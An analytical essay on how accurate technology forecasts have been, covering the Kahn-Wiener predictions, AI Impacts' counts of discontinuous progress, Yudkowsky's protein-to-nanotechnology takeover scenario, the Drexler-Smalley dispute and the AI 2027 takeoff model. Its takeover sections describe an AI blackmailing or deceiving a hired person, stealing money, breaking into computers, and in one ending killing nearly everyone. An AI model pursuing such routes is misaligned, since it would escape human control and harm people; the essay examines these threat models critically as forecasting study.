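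### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported how the whole list had turned out. Eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds had independently given each forecast one of five marks:

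1. "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay", for a good prediction that came true
3. "Not Yet", for something that might still happen
4. "Oops", for a prediction that was just wrong
5. "What?", short for "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight marks and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 percent passed, according to Muehlhauser's (2016) review, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The best marks went to forecasts about cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Forecasts about human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining received some of the worst.

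Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident. They wrote that for every item one could find a responsible opinion calling it very likely, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, they expected about twice as many as the judges found had arrived.

Muehlhauser considers a kinder interpretation, in which Kahn and Wiener meant only that 90 to 95 of the items each had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90 percent. But 90 items with a 65 percent chance each should still produce 58 or 59 successes. He prefers the harsher interpretation because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, including "true" artificial intelligence. Kahn and Wiener would have bet on these at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, which implies chances between 17 and 83 percent. If the first hundred items were all more likely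 than these, each must have had a chance above 83 percent.

It is harder to decide whether 45 percent is a poor score. Nobody polled other experts about the same list in 1967, and a forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" may have seemed obvious to them. Many of the other items were vague, and the judges disagreed most about forecasts like "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which people could interpret in almost any way.

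About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50 percent. Albright attributes the difference to long, steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing. Forecasters could already see those trends in 1967 and only had to extend them.

The same trends can mislead people who apply them elsewhere. The economist John Kay looked back at the futurology of the 1960s and argued that "one extraordinary sector, electronics" had led people to exaggerate how fast everything else was changing (Kay 1998, *The future is not what it used to be*). AI falls between the two groups. Its hardware improved on a fairly predictable schedule, but that schedule alone was not enough to predict when neural networks would become useful.

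### "Not Yet" or "Oops"

Albright's scale separates a timing error from an idea that was simply wrong, but averaging the judges' marks hides the distinction. If four judges say "Okay" and four say "Oops", the average is 3, the same as if all eight said "Not Yet". The pass mark was also strict. Seven marks of "Okay" and one of "Not Yet" average 2.125, which counts as a failure. The 55 percent failure rate therefore can't be read as the share of technologies that were never coming. Muehlhauser notes that averaging ranked categories is not strictly legitimate, though he doubts that it changed the overall result much.

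Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the same hundred forecasts himself to find out why Albright's judges had been so harsh. He judged that 49 percent had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 percent were close. If all the close forecasts were timing errors, then timing errors made up about half of the misses. This estimate is rough because Hines was the only grader and did not explain whether "close" meant nearly on time or partly right.

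Kahn and Wiener also listed ten "radical possibilities" that they did not expect by 2000, "or perhaps ever". The ten included antigravity, interstellar travel, routine use of extrasensory perception, and life expectancies above 150 years. None of those four has happened. Their negative forecasts were therefore more accurate than their positive ones, although predicting that antigravity would not arrive took little skill.

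### Hitting the date or beating the deadline

Fye and colleagues (2013) graded forecasts that named a year. They counted a forecast as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 therefore succeeded if the event came between 2014 and 2026. About 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did, even though they had more years of leeway.

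By this rule, Wilbur Wright's 1901 forecast of "fifty years" would have counted as a success if people had first flown between 1936 and 1966. It fails because flight came too early, but in Fye's percentages it would look the same as a forecast of something that never happened. The 14 percent figure is also a poor guide to very long forecasts, because Fye and colleagues removed forecasts with horizons of more than twenty years as outliers.

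Kott and Perconti (2018), two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more positive conclusion in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article, and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists graded the forecasts, mostly as true or false but with partial credit where it seemed fair. Kott and Perconti describe the overall accuracy as "quite high". They also found that accuracy differed sharply between technologies for gathering and processing information and technologies with physical effects, such as weapons and armour. Albright's judges had found a similar split between computing and everything else.

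The two groups probably reached such different results, 14 percent and "quite high", mostly because they counted different things as success. Kott and Perconti gave a forecast full credit if, by 2020, anyone in any technologically developed country had built and fully tested the system, offered it for sale, or put it into even experimental use. The system could have arrived fifteen years early, and no army had to have bought it. By that standard, a 1960 forecast of an office videophone by 1975 would have been entirely true, since AT&T was leasing them in 1970. AT&T's actual forecast, of the number of sets in use, would still have been badly wrong.

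Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to grade, which probably raised the score, and removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", which may have lowered it. All the graders worked for the US Army, which may have made them generous to forecasts about army technology. Even so, it is plausible that people can often predict what engineers will have built in twenty-five years, but much less often when they will build it.

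Another study they review seems to contradict this. Halal (2013) reported errors of only about plus three or minus one years for forecasts ten years ahead. But his forecasters predicted when a technology would reach 30 percent adoption in industrialised countries. A technology that will be that common in ten years has often left the laboratory already, so the forecasters may have been extrapolating from existing sales rather than predicting an invention.

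The choice of grader can affect a forecaster's score as much as the choice of rule. A widely repeated claim is that 127 of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 147 predictions, or 86 percent, were correct or nearly correct. The writer Dan Luu graded the list behind the claim and got 7 percent. He also graded other people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which he used to avoid choosing people for their successes or failures. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent, and several others' predictions were too vague to grade.

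Luu thinks Kurzweil went wrong by expecting exponential growth almost everywhere. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu found that the increase in the United States was about 0.2 years per year and slowing. Kurzweil made the mistake Kay described by expecting human bodies to improve at the pace of electronics.

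### Measuring a jump

Most of these studies are about whether and when. For how fast, the largest collection of evidence comes from AI Impacts, whose figures for aircraft and the atomic bomb come from the same project. The researchers compare each new record with the trend before it:

jump in years = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly gain − years since the old record

In their example, the old record is 600 units, progress has been running at 2 units a year, and five years later somebody reaches 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. They call a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. They call a jump robust if they judge that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke with it.

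The calculation divides by the earlier rate, so the same gain produces a bigger jump in a slow field than in a fast one. If progress in the example had been 40 units a year, the 200 units would have been exactly five years' progress and the jump would have been zero. A technology that improves very quickly can therefore transform an industry without ever counting as discontinuous.

The group examined 38 trends. It found jumps of more than ten years in 20 of them and large jumps in 15. Many of the large ones depended on doubtful data or on how the researchers drew the earlier trend. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, which counts 37 trends, describes each of the ten:

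| Date | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern*, a steamship | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
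| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing with a military load | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| 1945 | Atomic bomb | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of crossing with a military load | About 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

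The study found no jump of even ten years in either of its two measures of AI, the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 and the error rate in the 2012 image-recognition competition. The image-recognition result agrees with the earlier estimate of four to six years. Penicillin did not produce a jump in the decline of American syphilis deaths either, so a technology can be very important without showing up as a jump in the trend one would expect it to change.

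### How the large jumps happened

Some of the ten jumps came from gradual improvement that did not show up in the measure until a technology crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wrights' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner six years later. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But aircraft could not fly that far until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as ships, so sixteen years of improvement in aircraft speed entered the Atlantic record all at once.

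A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Any missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone tracking the speeds of rockets and aircraft could have predicted this jump. Like *k* in the Chicago reactor, the speed of rockets was a better guide to the jump than the existing record was.

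Several of the jumps changed little at first. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after about a month, and eight years passed before another worked. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. It was most useful for laying the second telegraph cable. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air and hit Paris from 75 miles away, but it was too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a city.

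The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump also depends heavily on how one draws the earlier trend. Warships had been growing faster and faster. If one extends that acceleration instead of assuming steady growth, the 400 years shrink to 11 or 13. The accelerating curve pointed to ships of unlimited size within about a decade, but it apparently took forty years for anybody to build a bigger one. Grace was glad to have an example of what happens when people reach a predicted singularity. (In this case, the owners lost money.)

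In other cases the lasting change was a faster rate of progress. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, had risen by about 0.4 degrees a year before a 1987 discovery raised it by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at that rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, a change that a count of jumps alone would leave out.

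### An upper bound, and a second count

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had jumps that were both large and robust. AI Impacts calls such figures a loose upper bound because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, often at other people's suggestion. An ordinary technology should jump less often. But the researchers did not follow every trend from its beginning, so they may have missed some jumps. They also warn that the data probably contain many small errors.

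Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, whose editors presumably had not chosen entries with jumps in mind. He read about each technology and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He thought progress had been discontinuous in 19 cases, might have been in 13 and probably had not been in 18. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies.

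Sempere relied on quick judgements instead of data, so these 12 are not equivalent to AI Impacts' large and robust jumps. He guessed that a proper investigation would confirm about a third of them, or four in 50. A researcher from AI Impacts then compared the two lists. The group had already investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere thought might have had big jumps, and had confirmed three. That is slightly more than a third, but seven cases are too few to show whether his guess was right. The researcher added that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, were so broad that they were almost guaranteed to contain a jump.

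Sempere's list probably also has a selection problem. An encyclopaedia's history of technology mostly covers inventions that succeeded, so his percentage describes technologies that arrived and mattered, not those that people tried and failed to build.

He then tried to apply his count to AI. He started from about a 10 percent chance that a technology ever has a large and robust jump and raised it to 30 percent for AI. If AI was going to have such a jump, he put the chance at perhaps 2 percent a year, which gives an overall chance of 5 to 6 percent over ten years. He admitted that he had not made the adjustment in any principled way, and that these rates might hold only while humans were doing the research. The argument for a fast takeoff is about what happens after humans stop doing the research, which is where his estimate is least reliable.

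A reader of Sempere's count objected to the whole approach, arguing that with enough hindsight almost any development looks smooth on some graph. The reader thought it would be more useful to ask whether the effects came too suddenly for other people to respond, and whether progress in ships, for example, had looked continuous to the Aztecs. Bostrom similarly defined takeoff speeds by what people would have time to do, but neither AI Impacts nor Sempere measured whether people had time to respond.

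### Nobody has counted the correct denials

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a count of how often experts who called a technology impossible turned out to be right. Such a count would be the most direct test of the defenders' argument from precedent. It would be hard to compile, because people remember experts who were wrong, such as Newcomb on flying machines, and have mostly forgotten those who were right, such as the scientists who dismissed rainmaking with dynamite.

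The closest substitute is Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, which compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions of change. But not all predictions that things would stay the same were impossibility forecasts, since someone could expect farmers to keep their horses without claiming that nobody could build a tractor.

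Wise also found that expertise in the particular field made no difference to accuracy, and that general technical expertise made little difference. If that still holds, confident denials and promises from eminent scientists deserve less weight than people usually give them. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which suggests that it would be harder to forecast what an AI would do after it arrived than to forecast the AI itself.

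Kott and Perconti describe a much smaller test, in which researchers in 1981 listed 18 possible developments in mental health care and forecast that nine would happen by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result suggests some skill, but the forecasts were more about health care than invention.

The success rate of denials also depends on what people choose to deny. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score because Caplan mostly waits for others to make rash predictions and then bets against them. (Luu picked Caplan from memory, not from the Wikipedia list.) Physicists who reject every perpetual-motion machine would have an even longer record of correct predictions, but we would learn very little from it about denials of technologies that competent people are trying to build.

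In a comment on Aird's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested using AI Impacts' jumps as a rough random sample and checking how many had surprised experts. At least four of the ten jumps followed a prominent denial. Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy, Newcomb had dismissed long-distance flight, and Vannevar Bush had said that an accurate intercontinental missile would be impossible for many years. Physicists had also understood the accepted theory of superconductivity to rule it out above about 30 kelvin, until a ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin in 1987. But this tally includes only denials that preceded a jump, so it doesn't show how far to trust a denial. That would require collecting denials, including the forgotten ones, and checking how each turned out.

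Anyone who tried would also have to decide when to count a "never" as correct, since a single working machine could refute the forecast however much time had passed. They would need a cut-off, perhaps fifty years without a success, and would then be measuring how often experts were right to say "not within fifty years".

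## Protein folding and molecular machines in takeover scenarios

Most precedents in the AI debate come from other technologies, but one comes from a takeover scenario. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky described how an AI that thinks quickly might come to act quickly. His scenario began with the AI solving protein folding, which means predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Some of his readers doubted anyone would solve this problem soon. In 2020 a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, largely solved it. The rest of the scenario depends on machines built from molecules, which nobody has made.

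### A week from protein to machine

Yudkowsky told the story in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and he argues that physics would allow a brain a million times as fast as ours. Such a mind would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week.

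Yudkowsky argues that the AI need not stay limited by the speed of human hands. He calls the opposite assumption "the failure of imagination", because molecules react in far less than a billionth of a second and no law of physics requires tools to be slow. He imagines a civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move at microns per second. Its people would put all their creativity into finding the shortest way to build faster arms. His candidate for the AI's faster arms is molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule and can copy itself.

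In outline, his route has five steps:

| Step | Time Yudkowsky gives it |
|---|---|
| The AI becomes able to design proteins for chosen jobs | None (the clock starts here) |
| Commercial laboratories make the molecules to order | 72 hours at some laboratories |
| A person whom the AI has paid, blackmailed or fooled does the manual work | None |
| The proteins form a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions | None |
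| That machine builds better ones, in stages, up to molecular nanotechnology | None |
| All five steps | About a week |

If the order takes three days, about four are left for everything else. Yudkowsky says he made this route up, and that a mind with thousands of years to think might find a better one. He does not offer it as a forecast, and he warns that each added detail makes a story less probable, even though people often judge it more probable. If something blocks one route, the AI can choose another. As with Gwern's many routes to flight, this argument fails if every route runs into the same obstacle, and a need for long experiments could be such an obstacle.

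Much of the speed in Yudkowsky's scenario comes from this route to nanotechnology. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson raised the idea of output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded wrong except at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology, and he allowed "some number of years" for the AI to reach a critical point first.

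### The CASP14 test

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, far too many for any computer to try.

In 1998 computer scientists proved that even a simplified version of the protein-folding problem belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is always fast. Some of Yudkowsky's readers took this kind of result as a reason to doubt the first step of his takeover scenario. But many real proteins fold in less than a second, so a program that only has to predict how those fold may never have to solve the worst cases. Gwern made a similar argument about such proofs concerning AI.

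Since 1994 the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, has tested prediction methods every two years. The organisers find proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. They give the competing teams only the amino-acid sequences, then compare the predictions with the measurements. The main score runs from 0 to 100:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

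P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions. The other three percentages use limits of two, four and eight ångströms. A prediction that gets 70, 90, 98 and 100 percent of the amino acids within the four limits scores 89.5, the average of the four. CASP's organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

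In the 2020 round, CASP14, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all proteins. Its median was 87 in the hardest category, where teams had no similar known structure to copy. The best team in that category had scored about 40 in 2016, and an earlier AlphaFold had scored a little under 60 in 2018. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said the problem was "in some sense" solved.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from patterns learned from known structures, rather than by simulating the atoms as they fold. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures, nearly all determined by experiment, from a public database that opened in 1971. The program also compares a protein with related proteins in other species, because amino acids that tend to change together as the proteins evolve probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold has since saved biologists many measurements,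 but it could not have done so without the fifty years of experiments behind its training data.

### From a shape to a working part

By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all of those then catalogued. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. In that year's CASP, the best methods got the overall fold right for almost all individual protein units, but large assemblies and RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, remained difficult.

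The programs are also weaker at predicting movement. AlphaFold usually predicts one static shape, but many proteins work by changing shape. When DeepMind ran AlphaFold 2 on nearly all human proteins in 2021, it produced confident predictions for the positions of only 58 percent of the amino acids, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape.

Yudkowsky's first step requires protein design as well as prediction, because the AI has to start with a function and find a sequence that will perform it. David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature in 2003, seventeen years before AlphaFold 2's success. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind.

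Protein design has improved fastest at making proteins that bind to a chosen target. In 2022 Baker's group was testing tens of thousands of designs for each target, and for most targets fewer than one in a hundred worked. A year later, about 19 percent of the designs from its program RFdiffusion worked, and the group needed to test fewer than a hundred per target. BindCraft, a program that a team based largely in Lausanne described in *Nature* in 2025, had success rates of 10 to 100 percent, depending on the target.

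By October 2026 people had achieved much of the first step, at least for simple jobs. The second was already commercially routine in 2008. People have made almost no progress on the fourth and fifth steps, in which the proteins become a machine that builds other machines. In 2022 Baker's group designed protein parts that fit together like a ring on an axle. The ring can sit at several angles, but nothing drives it round in a chosen direction. Nobody has designed a protein machine from scratch that takes instructions and builds something else, let alone a better version of itself.

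The six years since CASP14 have shown that protein folding was not the last hard problem in Yudkowsky's scenario. The AI would therefore have to do most of the work after it could solve folding, which is when his one-week estimate begins. The six years do not refute that estimate, because no mind a million times as fast as ours was available to take the next steps.

### Fodor's objection

James Fodor disputed Bostrom's fast takeoff in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, and in 2022 he criticized several takeover stories, including Yudkowsky's. He thinks their writers assume that science is limited mainly by the number and intelligence of researchers. By his figures, the number of academic papers published each year has risen more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no obvious acceleration in progress. He argues that instruments and data often limit how fast science advances.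 Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests to him that ideas emerge once their prerequisites are in place.

Building things takes longer still. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten to build and fit out. Fodor expects even a very capable AI to need years to build a molecular factory, because the work would require precise equipment, special materials, repeated testing, and skills that people learn only by doing. He also doubts that an AI could recruit the people it needed through text and video. He notes that leaders such as Napoleon won loyalty largely through their personal presence and record.

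The fighter and the carrier are poor comparisons for a protein. Shipyard workers cut and weld tens of thousands of tons of steel for a carrier, while a laboratory can make a new protein in days. New drugs, Fodor's other example, are a better comparison. Chemists can often make a promising molecule quickly, but companies then spend years testing it. Much of that time is spent on safety, which a hostile AI could ignore, but as Fodor points out, it would still have to find out whether its invention worked.

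His figure for academic papers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Having a hundred times as many researchers is not the same as having one researcher who thinks a hundred times as fast, because the larger group has to train, compete for money and read one another's work. But the comparison does show that adding more thought to science has not reliably sped it up.

### How many experiments a better designer would need

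Some critics go further and say that no intelligence, however great, can reason its way to a new technology without experiments. One of their reasons is that written knowledge is full of errors and gaps. Probability textbooks often use biased coins, but it is extremely hard to bend or weight a real coin so that it favours one side when tossed and caught. Chipmakers depend on know-how that their staff never write down. A wafer of chips also spends many weeks in the factory, however clever its designer is.

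Defenders reply that a better designer needs fewer experiments, which is a more modest claim than needing none. Boeing gives them a good example. It tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009, because its computer simulations had improved so much. (The 787 still reached its first airline more than three years late, mostly because of trouble with suppliers and assembly.)

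The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. The physicists at Los Alamos were so sure of the uranium bomb that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test, but they insisted on testing the more complicated plutonium bomb in New Mexico before it was used. Their confidence in the uranium design also rested on years of measuring how neutrons behave.

A simple formula helps to show what the two sides disagree about:

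total time = thinking time + (rounds of experiment × time per round)

Suppose a project takes people ten years, with six spent thinking and four spent on sixteen three-month rounds of experiments. An AI that thinks a million times as fast would finish the thinking in about three minutes, but the experiments would still take four years unless it could run fewer or shorter rounds. In Yudkowsky's scenario, each order takes three days, so a week has room for two rounds. Defenders of the one-week timeline therefore have to believe that a good enough designer could get from its first proteins to machines that build machines in about two rounds, or could soon find a much faster way to experiment.

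Counting rounds of testing is fairer to the defenders than counting experiments, since an AI could run many experiments at once. If a machine needs twenty new parts and each design has an even chance of working, the chance that all twenty work at the first attempt is about one in a million. But if the AI orders eight versions of each part and tests them at the same time, it has about a 92 percent chance of finding a working version of every part in a single round. This assumes that the AI can test each part separately and that parts which work alone also work together. The second assumption often fails in practice.

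In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky warns against confusing the speed of research with the speed of the resulting technology. The first nuclear reactor took years to build, but once it was running, its neutrons doubled every two minutes. The week in his scenario corresponds to the time spent building the reactor. He could reply that the builder would think very fast, but that would speed up only the thinking part of the work. This limit matters less for AI research, where many experiments consist of running software.

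The best evidence would be the number of rounds designers need to make a device of a given complexity, and how that number changes as their programs improve. The results for proteins that stick to a target are a start, and they favour the defenders, since designers went from more than a hundred tests per success to a handful in about three years. But those figures count the designs tested within a round, not the rounds, and each protein has only one simple job. Results for harder tasks, such as making a motor that turns one way or a machine with ten designed parts, would be better evidence. If designers came to need only one or two rounds even as the devices grew more complex, Yudkowsky's week would become much more plausible. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a series of such round counts.

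Some defenders of takeover scenarios drop molecular machines and suggest that an AI could make or steal money, break into computers, and hire or trick people into doing what it wants. An AI that took over this way would depend on human industry for electricity and spare parts, and power grids might fail within days or weeks if people stopped running them. One answer is that a few robots with solar panels could slowly rebuild what they needed. That might be enough for the AI to survive, but nobody claims it could rebuild chip factories in a week.

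### Drexler and Smalley

People were arguing about whether molecular factories are possible well before Yudkowsky wrote his scenario. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). In *Nanosystems* (1992) he analysed the molecular arms that Yudkowsky cites, each of which would perform more than a million operations a second.

Even at a million atoms per second, one arm would need about 1.6 million years to place the roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ atoms in a milligram of carbon. About 600 million arms could do it in a day, and if the arms could copy themselves, a single one would reach that number in about thirty doublings. Any fast version of the scenario therefore requires self-copying.

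Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a ball-shaped form of carbon, thought such machines could never work. In *Scientific American* in 2001 he gave two reasons, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. To control a reaction, a machine would need enough fingers to manage all the atoms around the one it was placing, but the fingers are made of atoms too, so that many would not fit. The atoms would also stick to the fingers and not come off.

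In a December 2003 exchange with Smalley in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His devices would position reactive molecules so that they reacted through ordinary chemistry. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar, assembling proteins according to genetic instructions without fingers of the kind Smalley described.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a reaction) might do precise chemistry, but asked what liquid it would work in. Enzymes mostly need water, and he thought machinery limited to water could never make steel or a silicon chip. Drexler answered that his factories would work without any liquid, using conveyors and positioning devices. Smalley replied that Drexler had left real chemistry behind, and accused him of frightening children with stories of self-copying robots. The exchange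 ended there, and Smalley died in 2005.

Smalley's argument about fingers has the same fault as Newcomb's argument about flight. It rules out one mechanism, but Drexler had proposed a different one. In 2003, researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a crystal's surface and put others in their place. This showed that a tip can release an atom, though moving atoms one by one is still very far from factory production.

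His question about water is harder to answer, and it bears directly on Yudkowsky's scenario, which begins with proteins that work in water and ends with machinery that could make almost anything. Drexler has proposed intermediate stages, but nobody has shown by experiment that one can get from such proteins to such machinery.

The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, whether this kind of manufacturing was feasible. *A Matter of Size* (2006), their review of the federal nanotechnology programme, accepted that theoretical calculations could be made, but found that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. Twenty years later, nobody has built Drexler's factory or found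 a physical law that forbids it, so it is still unclear whether Smalley was right to say "never".

### "No later than 2010"

In an essay he last updated in 1999, which Garfinkel quotes at length, Yudkowsky wrote of nanotechnology's arrival, "My own guess would be no later than 2010". He mentioned a trend line that put it at around 2035, but he thought new microscopes able to move single atoms had made the trend out of date. He believed Drexler was then predicting about 2013. Yudkowsky expected people to destroy themselves with nanotechnology unless a superintelligent AI came first. The essay already contained the basic idea of the 2008 scenario, since he supposed that 100 kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein that would lead to nanotechnology overnight.

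Garfinkel presents this as one of several overconfident forecasts. Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time. Garfinkel says that he picked bad predictions on purpose, that he expected a full review to make Yudkowsky's record look better, and that there was about an even chance he would later want to correct something in his post. He still thinks the example is informative because it resembles Yudkowsky's present view of AI, a very confident forecast of doom from a technology that has not arrived. One commenter replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and suggested discounting Yudkowsky's confidence while taking his ideas seriously.

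Yudkowsky had disowned the essay long before Garfinkel's post. He told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". Garfinkel is not satisfied, because he recalls that Yudkowsky, in writing about his early mistakes, mostly explained why he was slow to worry about AI and said little about his own record as a forecaster.

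It seems fair to let Yudkowsky disown what he wrote at twenty. The missed date is also weak evidence against the 2008 scenario, in which an AI builds nanotechnology in a week but no year is specified. The guess of 2010 was wrong, but it will count as a timing error only if somebody eventually builds the machines. The date projected by the trend line that Yudkowsky set aside is still nine years away.

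## AI 2027: a fast-takeoff scenario checked against its dates

Yudkowsky's one-week takeoff has no start date, so no one can show that it is late. *AI 2027*, a takeoff scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues, can be checked against the calendar. It describes how AI might go from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027, and gives figures for revenue, computing power and test scores along the way.

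Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Their story follows an invented company called OpenBrain. Alexander summarizes the timeline in a post on his blog, *Introducing AI 2027*. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research itself. AI passes human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down to make its systems safe. In the other, it races a Chinese competitor, and the AI eventually takes over and kills nearly everyone.

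People usually call this a fast takeoff, although it lasts months and so counts as moderate in Bostrom's classes.

### A century of research in a year

The story's speed comes from a separate model. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, defined four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does any programming task in AI research as well as the company's best programmer, but 30 times faster, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher.
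- A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job that well, including choosing which experiments to run.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than the best human.
- An artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

For each step they estimated how many years people would need to take it without AI help and with a fixed supply of chips. They then estimated how many times faster the research would go with the AI available at that point. Roughly,

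time for a step = human-only years / speed-up

These are their median estimates, which assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027:

| Milestone | Median date | Date in the story | Speed-up in research | Human-only years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 | 5 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | August 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
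| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

In the first step, the speed-up rises from 5 times to 25 times as the AI improves. If it averages about 12 times, four years of human work takes four months. The last step needs 95 years of human work but takes about two months, because by then research is hundreds of times faster. In all, the AI does 118 years of human research in about a year.

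Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so the same model allows a takeoff of three months or of more than seventy years.

### Where the speed-ups come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder to make programming about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. If programming took half a team's time and nothing else changed, even instant programming would only double its pace. To reach 5, they suppose that the company would also reorganise its work, and could give all its chips to one urgent project at a time, run smaller experiments, and catch bugs before they spoiled a run. Their guesses for these benefits multiply to 5.8, which they lower to 5.

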